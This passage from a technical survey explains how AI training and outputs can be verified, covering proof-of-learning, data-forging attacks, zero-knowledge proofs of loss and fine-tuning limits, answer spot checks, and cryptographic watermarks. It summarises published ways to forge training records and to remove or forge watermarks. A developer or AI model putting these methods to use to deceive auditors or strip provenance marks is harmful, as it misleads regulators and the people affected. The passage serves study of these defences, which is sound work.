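2. It selects some of the intervals between checkpoints. Jia and colleagues recommend the largest changes in each pass through the data, because they expect a fake record to contain conspicuous jumps.
3. It loads the checkpoint at the start of each selected interval and repeats the $k$ steps on the listed batches.
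4. It accepts the interval if its own result is within a distance $\delta$ of the developer's next checkpoint.

The threshold $\delta$ has to be larger than the noise from honest hardware but much smaller than the distance between two independently trained models. Jia and colleagues measured both for a small image classifier. When they repeated an entire run from the same start with the same batches, the result was 0.955 times as far from the original as an independently trained model would be. When they repeated one step at a time, the largest error was about 0.001 on the same scale. Software settings that remove some of the randomness reduced the error for the whole run only to 0.57 and made the model less accurate. A verifier can therefore check short intervals but not a whole run from start to finish.

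### Two records within one tolerance

A toy version of the insurer's model shows what the threshold allows. The model has a single weight $w$, the share of each claim that the insurer pays, so it predicts a payout of $wx$ thousand dollars for a claim of $x$ thousand dollars. If the actual payout was $y$ thousand dollars and training minimises half the squared error, the gradient for that claim is $x(wx - y)$. The weight starts at 0.5, and the learning rate $\eta$ is 0.1.

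| | Batch A | Batch B |
|---|---|---|
| First claim | $2,000, paid $1,600 | $5,000, paid $2,901 |
| Second claim | $4,000, paid $2,400 | $4,000, paid $2,200 |
| Gradients | −1.2 and −1.6 | −2.005 and −0.8 |
| Average gradient | −1.4 | −1.4025 |
| New weight | 0.64 | 0.64025 |

Suppose the insurer trained on batch A and recorded a checkpoint of 0.64. The auditor repeats the step on a different chip and gets 0.64003, which is within a tolerance of 0.001. But if the insurer's record lists batch B instead, the auditor gets about 0.64025, which also passes, so the auditor cannot tell from this check which batch of claims the insurer used.

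A tolerance of 0.0001 would separate these two batches. But if batch B's payout had been $2,900 instead of $2,901, its average gradient would have been exactly −1.4, and no tolerance could have separated the two.

Changing a single bit of a file gives an unrelated hash. If the insurer had published a hash of its batch before training, it could not later present batch B, or even batch A with one payout changed by a dollar. But a hash also can't show that the auditor's 0.64003 is close to the insurer's 0.64. Jia and colleagues considered storing hashes of the checkpoints to save space, but decided against it because an honest developer would fail the check. Hashes work for files that the developer hands over unchanged, such as its data, but anything the auditor recalculates needs a tolerance.

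A real model has millions or billions of weights, and a substitute batch has to move nearly all of them correctly at once. This makes such batches much harder to find than in the toy example, and the security of the scheme depends on how much harder.

### A conjecture in place of a reduction

For proof-of-learning, Jia and colleagues require that faking a record take at least as much work, on average, as the original training. This is a modest goal by the standards of cryptography, because the attacker may need to do no more work than the honest developer. By comparison, making a hash commitment takes one evaluation of the hash function, while breaking its binding property takes an astronomical number.

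The main argument concerns a thief who has the final weights and tries to reconstruct a plausible history by working backwards. To undo one step, the thief has to solve

$$W_{t-1} - W_t - \eta\, g(W_{t-1}) = 0$$

for the earlier weights $W_{t-1}$. Any numerical method has to calculate the gradient at least once to check its answer, which costs about as much as an ordinary training step. Jia and colleagues therefore conjecture that reversing a training run with such methods always costs at least as much as training. They say they know of no way to prove it.

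A reduction would have covered every low-compute way of faking records, but the conjecture covers only one. It does not apply to a thief who writes down checkpoints that no training run would produce but that still pass the test. Jia and colleagues tried some fakes of this kind and showed that the scheme resisted those particular ones. In one, they joined a short, genuine training run to a stolen model, and the verifier caught the large jump at the join.

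### How the attacks went

Fakes that took less computation appeared within about a year. *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (Fang, Jia and colleagues, 2022) begins with attacks published by Zhang's team. Fang, Jia and colleagues could not get one of these attacks to work, and Zhang's team had not demonstrated it either. Another worked only when the verifier used loose settings, such as 100 steps between checkpoints and a tolerance that let the model differ by 10%. A verifier could stop it by checking shorter intervals.

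Fang and colleagues then presented their own attacks, which worked across different settings and needed a fraction of the resources that the earlier ones did. They assumed the attacker had the final weights and knew both the threshold and the rule for selecting intervals. All seven people who proposed the original scheme co-wrote this paper, so they accept that the scheme is broken as published.

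The attacks exploited the fixed threshold and the rule of checking the largest changes. Hardware noise varies during training, so a threshold wide enough for the noisiest honest step is too wide for the others. Checking the largest changes gives someone faking a record some control over what the verifier checks. Checking a sample would be safe if its validity guaranteed the validity of the rest, but nobody knows how to find such a sample without checking everything.

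As a partial repair, Fang and colleagues make the threshold depend on the size of the update. If $g$ is the update in the record and $g'$ is the verifier's, the verifier accepts only if

$$\|g - g'\| < \alpha \min(\|g\|, \|g'\|).$$

With $\alpha = 1$, this stopped every attack known at the time. The test is still loose, since it accepts any two updates of equal length that point less than 60 degrees apart. In the toy example, the updates were 0.14 and 0.14025, so batch B would pass easily.

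A better threshold may not exist. Fang and colleagues prove that there is a smallest threshold that accepts a given share of honest steps, and a largest one that keeps the share of accepted fakes below a given limit. If the first is larger than the second, no threshold does both. Whether this happens depends on the noise, which nobody has modelled accurately. They conclude that provably robust verification will have to wait until optimisation in deep learning is better understood.

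### Denying that the model saw some data

A developer can also falsify the record of a model it did train. Suppose a customer demands that the insurer stop using her claims, or sues because it used them without permission. The insurer could edit the record to replace every batch that contained her claims with a batch that omits them but produces nearly the same update, then present the edited record as evidence that the model was never trained on them. Researchers call this data forging too, although here the developer edits the record after training instead of shaping the training data to pass an audit.

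Early papers on this kind of forging reported small errors but did not compare them with hardware noise. Suliman, Halimi and colleagues made that comparison in *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice* (2024). They defined a game in which the attacker has the complete training record and the verifier picks a step at random. The attacker must supply a different batch of valid examples for that step, and wins if the verifier's recalculated weights are within a tolerance $\varepsilon$ of the recorded ones.

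The tests covered four models with between 1,601 and 5.7 million parameters. With ordinary 32-bit numbers, honest recalculation on the same type of chip was never off by more than about $10^{-6}$. When the attacker had to replace a whole batch, the error was at least 10,000 times the largest honest error. With bfloat16, a less precise 16-bit format, honest errors rose to as much as $6 \times 10^{-4}$, and errors from forged batches were still about 100 times as large.

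Replacing a single example in a large batch was easier, because the other examples make up most of the average. In bfloat16, with batches of 100, some of these forgeries were about as accurate as honest recalculation. But the attacker must replace the example every time it appears, usually once per pass through the data, and the error varied greatly between examples and stages of training. The forgeries worked best once the model already predicted the example well, because it then contributed little to the update.

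Suliman and colleagues conclude that a verifier who has measured the noise carefully can detect the existing attacks, but measuring it is difficult. For a small digit classifier, recalculating on the same model of chip gave errors of about $10^{-8}$, but moving between two types of chip could raise them to $10^{-6}$. A verifier who measured only its own chip and set the tolerance at $10^{-8}$ would reject an honest developer who had used the other type. Raising the tolerance would reduce this risk but allow forgeries with larger errors to pass.

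Baluta and colleagues had argued for a tolerance of zero, on the grounds that computer arithmetic is deterministic if the software, hardware and random seeds are the same. Suliman and colleagues confirmed that the error can be exactly zero on the same type of chip with deterministic settings. Between different types of chip, however, these settings increased the error.

Zero tolerance would not stop a batch with exactly the same gradient. For fully connected networks trained on one example at a time with a standard classification loss, Suliman and colleagues prove that no such substitute exists. For larger batches, they prove that there are infinitely many whenever

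$$db > d_1(d + b),$$

where $b$ is the number of examples in the batch, $d$ the number of input values per example and $d_1$ the number of neurons in the first hidden layer. With 32 images of 784 pixels each and a first layer of eight neurons, the left side is 25,088 and the right side 6,528, so substitutes exist. The condition can hold only if the batch has more examples than the layer has neurons. If it fails, the theorem does not show whether substitutes exist.

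The substitutes may also contain impossible values, such as fractional or negative pixels, which a verifier would reject. Suliman and colleagues conjecture that finding valid substitutes may be computationally infeasible. That would help verifiers a great deal, but no reduction supports this conjecture either. Even without forgeries, a verifier who wants to confirm that an example never appeared has to recalculate every step, which would take a great deal of computation for a large language model.

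### When the developer can spend as much as it likes

An insurer that trained on forbidden records may be willing to pay for the training again to hide the fact. Proof-of-learning is not designed to stop such an insurer, because it only targets attackers who spend less than the original training cost. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) defines a stricter problem, *proof-of-training-data*. The developer trains a model on a dataset $D^*$ and then claims to have used another dataset $D$. The developer is the attacker, and knows the true data, settings, checkpoints and final weights. The verifier must reject the false claim with high probability against every attacker whose computation is feasible, including one who spends as much as the original training cost or more.

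Choi and colleagues divide the task into two requirements.

- **Uniqueness.** The developer cannot find a second dataset that would lead to the same final weights if it trained on that dataset honestly.
- **Faithfulness.** If the checkpoints could not have come from training on the claimed data, the verifier can tell.

A training record cannot be unique if the developer can choose everything in it. For instance, the developer could claim that random initialization produced the final weights. A verifier can test whether the starting weights look random, but Choi and colleagues note that such tests are loose enough for an attacker to exploit. The developer could also arrange or invent training batches that steer the weights toward the values it wants.

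Their remedy has the developer commit in advance to a random seed that determines both the starting weights and the order of the data. The developer can then no longer pick convenient starting weights or reorder its data afterwards. This helps only if the developer cannot try many seeds and keep the best one, so someone else should have a say in choosing the seed. The remedy builds on Shavit's broader framework for verifying rules on large training runs, published earlier in 2023.

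Publishing a hash of the dataset before training would restrict the developer further. In the toy example, the insurer could look for batch B because it already knew that the weight had to end up at 0.64. If it has to commit to its false batch before training, it does not yet know what weight the batch must produce. It can still commit to clean data and secretly train on something else, but then its checkpoints will not follow from the committed data, and the verifier has to catch it by testing faithfulness.

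#### A test based on memorisation

Recalculating every interval would take as much computation as training, so Choi and colleagues designed a test that takes less. They found that language models briefly predict examples better just after training on them. For an example $d$ and a checkpoint $W$, they define memorisation as the average loss of $W$ on fresh validation examples minus its loss on $d$. Loss measures how badly the model predicts a text. In experiments with GPT-2 and with Pythia models of up to one billion parameters, average memorisation of examples peaked at the checkpoint immediately after the model trained on them.

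The size of this jump can also reveal missing data. The verifier picks a threshold so that a tenth of validation examples have jumps below it, and $F$ is the fraction of claimed training examples whose jumps are also below it. If the developer secretly left out a fraction $\kappa$ of the claimed examples, the missing ones should behave like validation examples, so about a tenth of them should fall below the threshold. $F$ should then be at least $0.1\kappa$, so $\kappa$ is at most about $F/0.1$. If $F$ is 2%, the developer probably left out no more than 20%. The verifier can estimate $F$ from a small sample.

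Choi and colleagues report that their methods catch all the practical attacks from the proof-of-learning literature, sometimes using as little as 1.3% of the original training computation. But those attacks targeted a different scheme, and the broken defence against model extraction showed that catching such attacks can be weak evidence of security. Attackers who know about the memorisation test may find ways around it. Choi and colleagues describe their methods as heuristic and not provably robust.

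Any check that takes little compute will also almost certainly miss a false dataset that differs from the true one in only a few examples. Such a check could help a regulator who suspects that a tenth of the data was forbidden, but not a customer who wants to know whether the insurer trained on her claim. The verifier also has to see the training data and weights, which the insurer wanted to keep secret.

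### An exact proof of a smaller claim

Zero-knowledge proofs can avoid the tolerance because they work with whole numbers in a finite number system, where every chip gets the same answer. The obstacle is the time needed to prove a whole training run. Kaizen, a 2024 system for proving that a neural network was trained correctly, takes 882 seconds per training step on a network with about 10 million parameters. At that speed, 10,000 steps would take 102 days.

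*zkLLMPoT*, published in October 2026, is much faster because it proves only the loss of a committed model on texts that the auditor chooses after the commitment, the same order as in commit-sample-prove. Despite its name, which stands for "zero-knowledge proof of training for large language models", it does not prove that the training took place. The estimated proving time is 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion, however long the training took. These estimates combine separate benchmarks of the main operations on artificial inputs, so a complete proof may take longer.

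Its soundness theorem concerns a developer who tries to get the auditor to accept a false value for the loss. The probability of success is at most

$$\varepsilon \leq \sum_a \varepsilon_a + \varepsilon_{\text{open}} + \varepsilon_{\text{bind}}.$$

The sum covers the separate proofs for the model's operations, such as multiplying matrices or applying a nonlinear function. The next term covers false openings of the commitments, and the last term covers breaking their binding property, which relies on discrete logarithms being hard to compute.

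For the four models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters, the proof consists of 1,166 to 1,926 smaller proofs. Each has a tiny error because the developer's claim is turned into a statement about polynomials, which the auditor checks at random points. Two different polynomials of degree 4 agree on at most four of the roughly $2^{255}$ available points, so a slightly false claim is about as likely to be caught as a very false one. These errors add up to less than $2^{-209}$. The other two terms are estimated at about $2^{-128}$ each, which brings the total to about $2^{-127}$.

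The paper calls this calculation the "numerical soundness error", but it gives the probability of successful cheating, not the size of any rounding error. Rounding occurs when the developer converts its weights to whole numbers on a fixed scale, and the proof applies to this converted copy. If the deployed model uses ordinary floating-point numbers, its loss may differ slightly from the certified value, and the theorem does not bound the difference.

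The audit itself also has a tolerance, because the auditor accepts any loss within a band set in advance. This is less of a problem than a tolerance on weights. According to *zkLLMPoT*, fine-tuning (further training of an existing model) typically changes the loss by about 0.3, far more than rounding does. In one published case, training on biomedical text reduced the loss on such text from 1.32 to 0.99. The auditor can choose a band that clearly separates the two values, but must calibrate it for each new task.

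The trade-off for this exactness is that the proof cannot establish which data the insurer used. The auditor can ask for the model's loss on a single text. An unusually low loss suggests that the model has memorised the text, but the text may also just be easy to predict.

### Proving that fine-tuning stayed within limits

Many developers fine-tune a published model, so an auditor may only need to know how much the new model differs from the old one. Shang and Chen (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Integrity for Modern Neural Networks*, propose zero-knowledge proofs for this purpose. Given commitments to the trusted base weights $W_0$ and the fine-tuned weights $W^*$, the developer proves that the difference $\Delta = W^* - W_0$ stays within an agreed limit on the number of changed weights, the rank of the change, or its size.

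The rank of a matrix is the number of independent patterns needed to build it. A popular method called LoRA keeps the rank low by adding a product of two narrow matrices to the original weights. To prove that $\Delta$ has rank at most $r$, the developer turns it into a polynomial $P(X, Y)$, commits to $r$ pairs of simpler polynomials, and shows that

$$P(x, y) = \sum_{k=1}^{r} f_k(x)\, g_k(y)$$

at a random point $(x, y)$ chosen by the verifier. If the rank is higher than $r$, the two sides are different polynomials and will almost certainly disagree there. The test for the number of changed weights also uses random checks.

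Shang and Chen report that, for a language model with 7 billion parameters, producing a 3.8-megabyte proof took 8.2 minutes and checking it took 0.31 seconds.

The rank test is exact, which can cause trouble for honest developers. Suppose the intended change to four weights is

$$\begin{pmatrix} 0.12 & 0.24 \\ 0.24 & 0.48 \end{pmatrix}.$$

This has rank 1, because the second row is twice the first. If the developer stores the new weights to one decimal place, and the old ones already had one, the change becomes

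$$\begin{pmatrix} 0.1 & 0.2 \\ 0.2 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix},$$

which has rank 2. In a large matrix, rounding can raise the rank from 8 to thousands, so the developer would fail the test despite having followed the rules. It can avoid this by keeping the LoRA matrices separate from the base weights.

The proposed limit on size allows some tolerance, but its published proof has a gap. Size here means the spectral norm, the most that $\Delta$ can stretch an input of length 1. The proof applies a bound that holds for the Frobenius norm (the square root of the sum of all squared entries) to the spectral norm, which can be much smaller. Suppose an update adds $\varepsilon$ to each of the 4,096 diagonal entries of a square matrix. Its spectral norm is $\varepsilon$, so it complies with a limit of $\varepsilon$. But the protocol's random checks would typically give values around $64\varepsilon$, far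 above the acceptance threshold of roughly $8\varepsilon$ at the settings Shang and Chen used. The protocol would reject an honest developer, and its guarantee for this limit should count as unproved.

Their definition of soundness is also too weak, because it requires only that some pair of models matching the two commitments obeys the limit. As with hashed models, it should require the developer to know the pair.

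Even a perfect proof would limit only the change in the weights. Shang and Chen acknowledge that a small change can greatly alter what a model does, and that an attacker might do harm within the permitted limits. They cite studies in which hidden malicious behaviour usually required larger or more complex changes than ordinary fine-tuning, but an attacker who knows the limits would try to produce such behaviour with smaller or simpler changes.

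### Spot checks on answers

Repeating one answer takes far less computation than repeating a training run, so auditors can check a model's answers by random sampling. In a commit-and-audit scheme such as CommitLLM, the provider commits to a record of its computation when it answers, before it knows which parts an auditor will examine.

Random checks work well against frequent cheating but poorly against rare cheating. If the auditor checks a random 1% of answers and always recognises a false one, a provider that cheats 500 times escapes detection with probability $0.99^{500}$, or about 0.7%. If it cheats only ten times, that probability is about 90%.

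An auditor who recalculates an answer on different hardware again needs a tolerance to recognise a false one. A language model gives every possible next token a score and, in the simplest case, picks the token with the highest score. If the two best tokens score 4.1002 and 4.1001 and hardware noise is around 0.0003, two machines that both run the model correctly may pick different tokens, and everything they generate after that may differ too. The auditor should therefore recalculate each token from the text the provider produced up to that point, much as a proof-of-learning verifier starts from the developer's own checkpoints.

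Suppose the insurer saves money by storing its weights at lower precision than the audited model did. This changes every score slightly. If most of the changes are smaller than the tolerance, the insurer will usually pass, and checking 100% of answers instead of 1% will not help much. To choose the tolerance, the auditor has to measure how much scores vary between machines that run the audited model, and how far the scores of cheaper substitutes deviate from it. If the two ranges overlap, the auditor will have to insist on particular hardware and software, or pay for an exact proof.

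## What have chosen-ciphertext and forgery games shown about watermarks in AI output?

A watermark is a hidden pattern in an AI model's output that the developer can detect with a key. It supports the claim that a particular text or image came from the developer's model, which is narrower than the claim a training record supports. Once the output is released, people may edit it, try to remove the pattern, or try to add the pattern to something the model never produced. Cryptographers have adapted the chosen-ciphertext and forgery games to these threats.

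Suppose the insurer's model writes the letters telling customers whether their claims succeeded, and the insurer watermarks every letter. A fraudster selling fake approval letters would want to forge the watermark, while an employee who used the model for a report that a person was supposed to write would want to remove the watermark from that report.

### Detecting, removing and forging

| Property | What the attacker may do | The attacker wins if |
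|---|---|---|
| Undetectability | Send prompts and read the answers | It can tell the watermarked model from the same model without a watermark, noticeably better than by guessing |
| Robustness | Send prompts, read the answers and, in stronger versions, query the detector | It produces a text close to one of the answers, and the detector does not flag it |
| Unforgeability | The same | It produces a text far from every answer it received, and the detector flags it |

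Undetectability also protects quality, because any noticeable loss of quality would reveal the watermark. Unforgeability follows the forgery game for signatures, except that the attacker's text must be *far from* the genuine texts, not just different. Changing a single character of a text invalidates an ordinary signature, but a watermark must survive such small edits to be useful. The last two games therefore need a definition of closeness, usually Hamming distance, which is the number of positions at which two strings of equal length differ.

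Most earlier work proved a weaker property than unforgeability, called soundness (unrelated to the soundness of proofs), which means that the detector almost never flags a text written without knowledge of the keys. Lin, Shahabi and Song (2026), in *Unforgeable Watermarks for Language Models via Robust Signatures*, point out that this protects people who have never seen the model's output but does not stop someone who collects watermarked texts from faking one.

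The attacker in all these games is an outsider, but a developer that holds the watermarking key can mark any text, including text from a different model. A watermark therefore cannot show that the insurer's audited model wrote a letter.

### Codes that look random

Most of the schemes with security proofs discussed here use pseudorandom codes, which Miranda Christ and Sam Gunn introduced in 2024. An error-correcting code adds redundancy to a message so that a receiver can read it even if some bits change in transit. A pseudorandom code does the same, but its codewords look like random bits to anyone without the key. *Ideal Pseudorandom Codes* (Alrabiah, Ananth and colleagues, 2024) describes the difficulty of making the same string look completely unstructured to one person and highly redundant to another.

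AI models use random bits to choose their output, so a developer can watermark the output by replacing those bits with a codeword. In an image generator, for example, the codeword can set the plus and minus signs of the random numbers the image starts from. The detector works backwards from the image to estimate the signs, then tries to decode them. If the codeword looks random, as it does in a pseudorandom code, so does the choice of image. Alrabiah and colleagues note that, conversely, if an undetectable, robust watermark works on a model asked for a random sequence of "apple" and "orange", the model's answers are codewords of a pseudorandom code.

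In Christ and Gunn's construction, the secret key is a long list of parity checks. Each check names $t$ positions in the codeword, and a string passes if an even number of those positions contain a 1. (The detector first removes a fixed random mask, without which a string of zeros would pass every check.) A random string passes about half the checks. A codeword would pass all of them if the encoder did not deliberately add some errors. If a fraction $\rho$ of the bits are wrong, the expected share of checks that pass is

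$$\frac{1 + (1-2\rho)^t}{2}.$$

With 10,000 checks, the detector flags a string that passes more than 60% of them. Choosing $t$ involves a trade-off, shown here for codewords of $2^{14}$ bits.

| Positions per check, $t$ | Checks passed with 10% errors | Possible checks an attacker would have to consider |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 75.6% | About $2^{39}$ |
| 7 | 60.5% | About $2^{86}$ |
| 14 | 52.2% | About $2^{160}$ |

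Larger checks are harder to guess but tolerate fewer errors. At $t = 14$, the detector would miss a codeword with 10% errors.

#### Learning parity with noise

The claim that codewords look random depends on a hardness assumption called *learning parity with noise*. Someone draws a hidden string $s$ of $g$ bits. A player receives many random lists of positions in $s$ and learns, for each list, whether the bits at those positions add up to an odd or an even number. If every answer is correct, the player can work out $s$ from slightly more than $g$ answers with ordinary algebra. But if, say, a random 10% of the answers are wrong, nobody knows a fast way to find $s$, or even to tell the answers from coin flips, and the assumption is that none exists.

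A codeword is a column of these noisy answers for a freshly drawn $s$. The public encoding key is the table of lists, which the developer arranges so that the correct answers pass the secret checks.

This use requires a stronger assumption than usual, because for codewords of $n$ bits the hidden string $s$ has only $g \approx (\log n)^2$ bits. An attacker whose running time is polynomial in $n$ can then take $2^{O(\sqrt{g})}$ steps, far more than any polynomial in $g$. Alrabiah and colleagues therefore assume that the problem resists attackers with that much time. Trying every possible $s$ takes about $n^{\log n}$ steps, which grows faster than any polynomial in $n$ but much more slowly than an exponential. Every construction known when they wrote had an attack with this kind of running time.

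### From one prompt to many

The first proofs of robustness covered only a single prompt and a single answer. In *Watermarking Language Models for Many Adaptive Users*, Cohen, Hoover and Schoenbach (2024) objected that users send many prompts. Even an honest user reads an answer, refines the question and pieces together a text from several replies. The existing definitions did not guarantee that the detector would flag such a text, even if the user had edited nothing.

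Cohen and colleagues gave the first definitions of robustness that cover a whole conversation, in which the attacker chooses each prompt after reading the previous answers. Cryptographers made the same change to definitions of signature security when they moved from fixed lists of messages to adaptive chosen-message attacks. Cohen and colleagues proved that one earlier watermark meets the new definition, and they conjectured that pseudorandom codes do too. In an early version of their paper, they also claimed that the old kind of robustness implied the new one for certain schemes, but they later withdrew the claim as incorrect.

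Alrabiah and colleagues cite an example that shows why the step matters. In it, a model watermarks its answers unless the prompt contains watermarked text. Under the old definition, the model is as robust as it would be without this exception, because an attacker who has never seen its output cannot trigger the flaw. But after seeing one answer, the attacker can trigger it by including that answer in the next prompt.

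Cohen and colleagues also proposed watermarks that identify which user generated a text. Checking a separate key for each of ChatGPT's 180 million users, the number reported at the time, would be far too slow. An identifier for that many people takes only 28 bits, so their detector reads it bit by bit. If up to $c$ users mix their outputs, the detector can still identify at least one of them without accusing an innocent user, though the amount of text it needs grows slightly faster than $c^2$.

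#### Proving the conjecture

Alrabiah and colleagues proved the conjecture for a slightly modified version of Christ and Gunn's code. In their game, the attacker has the public encoding key and may choose the encoder's random bits. It wins if it changes at most a fraction $\delta$ of a codeword's bits and the decoder then fails to return the original message.

Besides the developer's secret checks, codewords pass a huge number of other checks by accident, and the attacker has no information about which ones the detector uses. To defeat the detector reliably, the attacker would have to make most of the checks useless, counting both the secret and the accidental ones, and the proof shows that no small set of changes does this. The hardness assumption is needed only for undetectability, not for this part of the argument.

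If the code only has to signal that a watermark is present, it can withstand changes to any fraction $\delta$ of its bits below 1/2. No code can do better, because changing half the bits at random destroys all information. The limit falls to 1/4 if the code carries a message, because codewords for two different messages differ in about half their positions. Some string therefore differs from each in only about a quarter of its positions, and no decoder can return both messages.

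### A decoding oracle for watermarks

A watermark detector that anyone can query resembles the decryption service in the chosen-ciphertext game, where the attacker may submit any ciphertext except the challenge. But secure encryption must not be malleable, whereas a slightly altered watermark codeword should still decode to the same message. The watermark game therefore has to exclude all strings close to the challenge, as well as the challenge itself.

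Alrabiah and colleagues handle this by comparing two worlds. In the *real* world, the attacker submits messages to get codewords and strings to get the decoder's results, in any order. The *ideal* world has no code or key and works as follows.

1. For each message, the challenger returns a fresh random string and records the pair.
2. For each string the attacker wants to decode, the challenger looks for a recorded string that differs from it in at most a fraction $\delta$ of positions. If there is one, the challenger returns its message. Otherwise it reports a failure.
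3. The attacker guesses which world it is in.

A code is *ideal* if no feasible attacker can tell the two worlds apart. This definition covers everything the developer wants from the code. Codewords look random, slightly damaged codewords decode correctly, and strings far from every codeword fail to decode, even if an attacker designed them after many queries.

An ordinary pseudorandom code may fail this test by being too robust. If the decoder sometimes accepts strings with more than the permitted damage, the pattern of acceptances can reveal information about the key. To enforce a sharp limit, the encoder puts a random value in the message and uses a secret function of that value and the message to generate all its other random choices. After decoding, the detector can reconstruct the original codeword, count the differences between it and the string, and reject the string if there are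 too many. An authentication tag inside the message stops the attacker from creating its own valid codewords. This method closely resembles the Fujisaki–Okamoto transformation, which strengthens public-key encryption.

The definition has to change if the encoding key is public, because attackers can then make codewords that the challenger has never recorded. In the version Alrabiah and colleagues call CCA security, the challenger returns the recorded message for any string close to one of its own random strings and runs the real decoder on everything else. They prove that their construction meets this definition in the random-oracle model, but it tolerates changes to at most 1/32 of the bits, while the secret-key version keeps the full limit of 1/4.

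These results cover changed bits, not inserted or deleted ones. They therefore apply better to image generators, which start from a fixed number of values, than to text, where adding one word shifts everything after it.

### Signatures that survive editing

Lin and colleagues explain why an ideal code, which rejects strings that are far from every codeword, doesn't prevent forged watermarks in ordinary text. A language model often has little choice about the next word, so it cannot follow the codeword exactly, and the text contains only a damaged copy of it. A text far from everything the model wrote may therefore still be close to a codeword.

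Earlier schemes instead signed the text and hid the signature in the words that followed. This made the watermark unforgeable, but changing one bit of the signed part invalidated the signature. Lin and colleagues replace the ordinary signature with a *robust signature*, which remains valid for any text close to the signed one.

The construction uses a *property-preserving hash*, a function $h$ whose short outputs reveal whether two texts are close. To sign a text $y$, the developer computes $h(y)$ and signs it with an ordinary scheme to get a signature $\tau$. The robust signature is the pair $(h(y), \tau)$. To check it against a text $\zeta$, the verifier confirms that $\tau$ is valid for $h(y)$, then compares $h(y)$ with $h(\zeta)$.

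The security proof is a reduction with two cases. If a forger presents a hash that the developer never signed, it has won the ordinary forgery game. If it attaches a signed hash to a text that is far from the original, it has broken the security of the hash by finding two texts for which the hash comparison gives the wrong answer. The signatures can tolerate changes to a constant fraction of the bits, assuming only collision-resistant hashing and a secure ordinary signature scheme.

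To watermark a long text, the model writes it in blocks and hides the signature of each block in the next one. If the detector accepts a sequence of blocks, all but the last must be close to consecutive blocks from a single genuine answer. The guarantee excludes the last block because no later block contains its signature.

However, changing a few bits can change what a text means. If a fraudster replaces "declined" with "approved" in a long letter from the insurer, the altered letter is still close to the original, so the detector should flag it as the insurer's. A second property, *recoverability*, lets the detector reconstruct the original text, apart from the last block, so a customer could see that the insurer had written "declined".

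The version with a secret detection key tolerates changes to a constant fraction of each block. It relies on ideal codes, and therefore on the hardness of learning parity with noise. A version that lets anyone verify the watermark tolerates changes to only a fraction that shrinks as the blocks get longer. Both versions need text with plenty of randomness to be robust, but not to resist forgery.

### When the public can query the detector

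Google already lets the public check images for its SynthID watermark, and Anthropic has announced a detection service for its text watermarks. In *Provably Secure Diffusion Watermarking Against Removal Adversaries with Batched Detector Access*, Lee and Chang (2026) expect public access to watermark detectors to become normal, partly because of the transparency rules in the EU's AI Act. They ask how much this access helps someone remove a watermark from an image.

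An attacker may be able to remove even an undetectable watermark, because someone who already knows that an image is watermarked only needs to find a small change that makes the detector miss it. A robust code may not prevent this. The code limits how many bits may change, but the visible damage depends on how far the numbers behind those bits move, and a small movement can change many bits. An earlier defence hid the detector's decision boundary with a secret transformation of these numbers, and its designers proved that it worked against attackers who never query the detector.

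Lee and Chang define a stronger game.

1. The attacker receives samples with and without the watermark.
2. It submits one large batch of queries to the detector and receives all the answers.
3. It receives a fresh watermarked sample.
4. It alters the sample by at most a distance $\epsilon$ and wins if the detector no longer flags it.

Lee and Chang compare the added access with the lunchtime attack on encryption (CCA1), although a CCA1 attacker may choose each query after seeing the previous answer, which this attacker can't do. They argue that batches are realistic because services limit the number of queries per account, and an attacker can spread a fixed batch over many accounts. However, the theorem doesn't cover queries about the image the attacker wants to remove the watermark from, which someone who already has that image would naturally make.

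Lee and Chang show that an attacker with batched access can recover the earlier defence's secret transformation in polynomial time. The attack needs at least on the order of $d^2$ queries, ignoring logarithmic factors, where $d$ is the number of starting values. For the image generator Stable Diffusion 2.1, $d$ is 16,384 and $d^2$ is about 270 million. Lee and Chang call the attack prohibitive at this size, so the result shows that the earlier defence is insecure in the new game, but not that anyone could break it in practice.

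Their replacement uses an idea from hybrid encryption, in which a long-term key protects a fresh key for each message. Half of the starting values contain a random number encoded with a pseudorandom code, and that number determines a new secret transformation for the other half. Learning about one image's transformation therefore doesn't help an attacker with the next image.

By the theorem, no feasible attacker limited to changes of size $\epsilon$ does noticeably better than someone who adds random noise of size $\sqrt{2}\,\epsilon$. The factor of $\sqrt{2}$ arises because an attacker may be able to identify one half of the values and change only those, which makes the change per value $\sqrt{2}$ times as large. Within that half, it can do no better than random noise. The guarantee is relative to random noise, so if noise of that size removes the watermark, an attacker can too. The theorem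 also assumes a secure pseudorandom code.

### Sound proofs and weak parameters

All the proofs so far are asymptotic. They show that an attacker's advantage becomes negligible as the codewords get longer, but not how secure a code of a given length is. *Cryptanalysis of LDPC-Based Pseudorandom Error-Correcting Codes* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) estimated the security of Christ and Gunn's code using realistic settings for a text watermark and an image watermark.

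They report three attacks, all of which assume that the attacker has the public encoding key, so a developer that keeps this key secret is not directly exposed to them. The table gives the estimated work in bits, where $b$ bits means about $2^b$ operations. The ranges cover checks of 3 to 14 positions for text and 3 to 7 for images.

| Result | Property broken | Text watermark | Image watermark |
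|---|---|---|---|
| Recovery of part of the secret key | Undetectability | 21 to 100 bits | 22 to 45 bits |
| Weak keys produced by the key generator | Undetectability | 23 to 94 bits | 23 to 56 bits |
| Removal of the watermark | Robustness | 72 to 74 bits | 49 to 57 bits |

Cryptographers usually aim for 128 bits of security. Wang and colleagues calculate that the schemes aimed for 48 to 202 bits for text and 39 to 86 for images. At every setting, the fastest attack takes fewer operations than the target calls for. With three positions per check, the usual choice for images, it takes about $2^{22}$ (four million) operations, which is trivial for any computer. The operation counts for weak keys include the search for a vulnerable key among many, so they do not measure the security of a particular developer's key.

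Wang and colleagues also tested the attacks on real models. On images from Stable Diffusion, with three positions per check, the first two attacks detected 93% and 96% of the watermarks and raised no false alarms. Every key the researchers generated with three positions per check was weak, compared with 2.3% of keys with four. The third attack removed the watermark from 67 of 100 images when each pixel value could change by at most 8 on a scale of 255, and from 96 when the limit was 16.

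Even the developer's own detector could not find the text watermark at the usual settings for randomness. Detection began to work once the model's choices were so random that the text mixed languages, and it worked better when the text was almost unreadable. The secret-key version of Lin and colleagues' scheme builds on the same kind of watermark, so it needs a better way to embed codewords to be practical for ordinary text.

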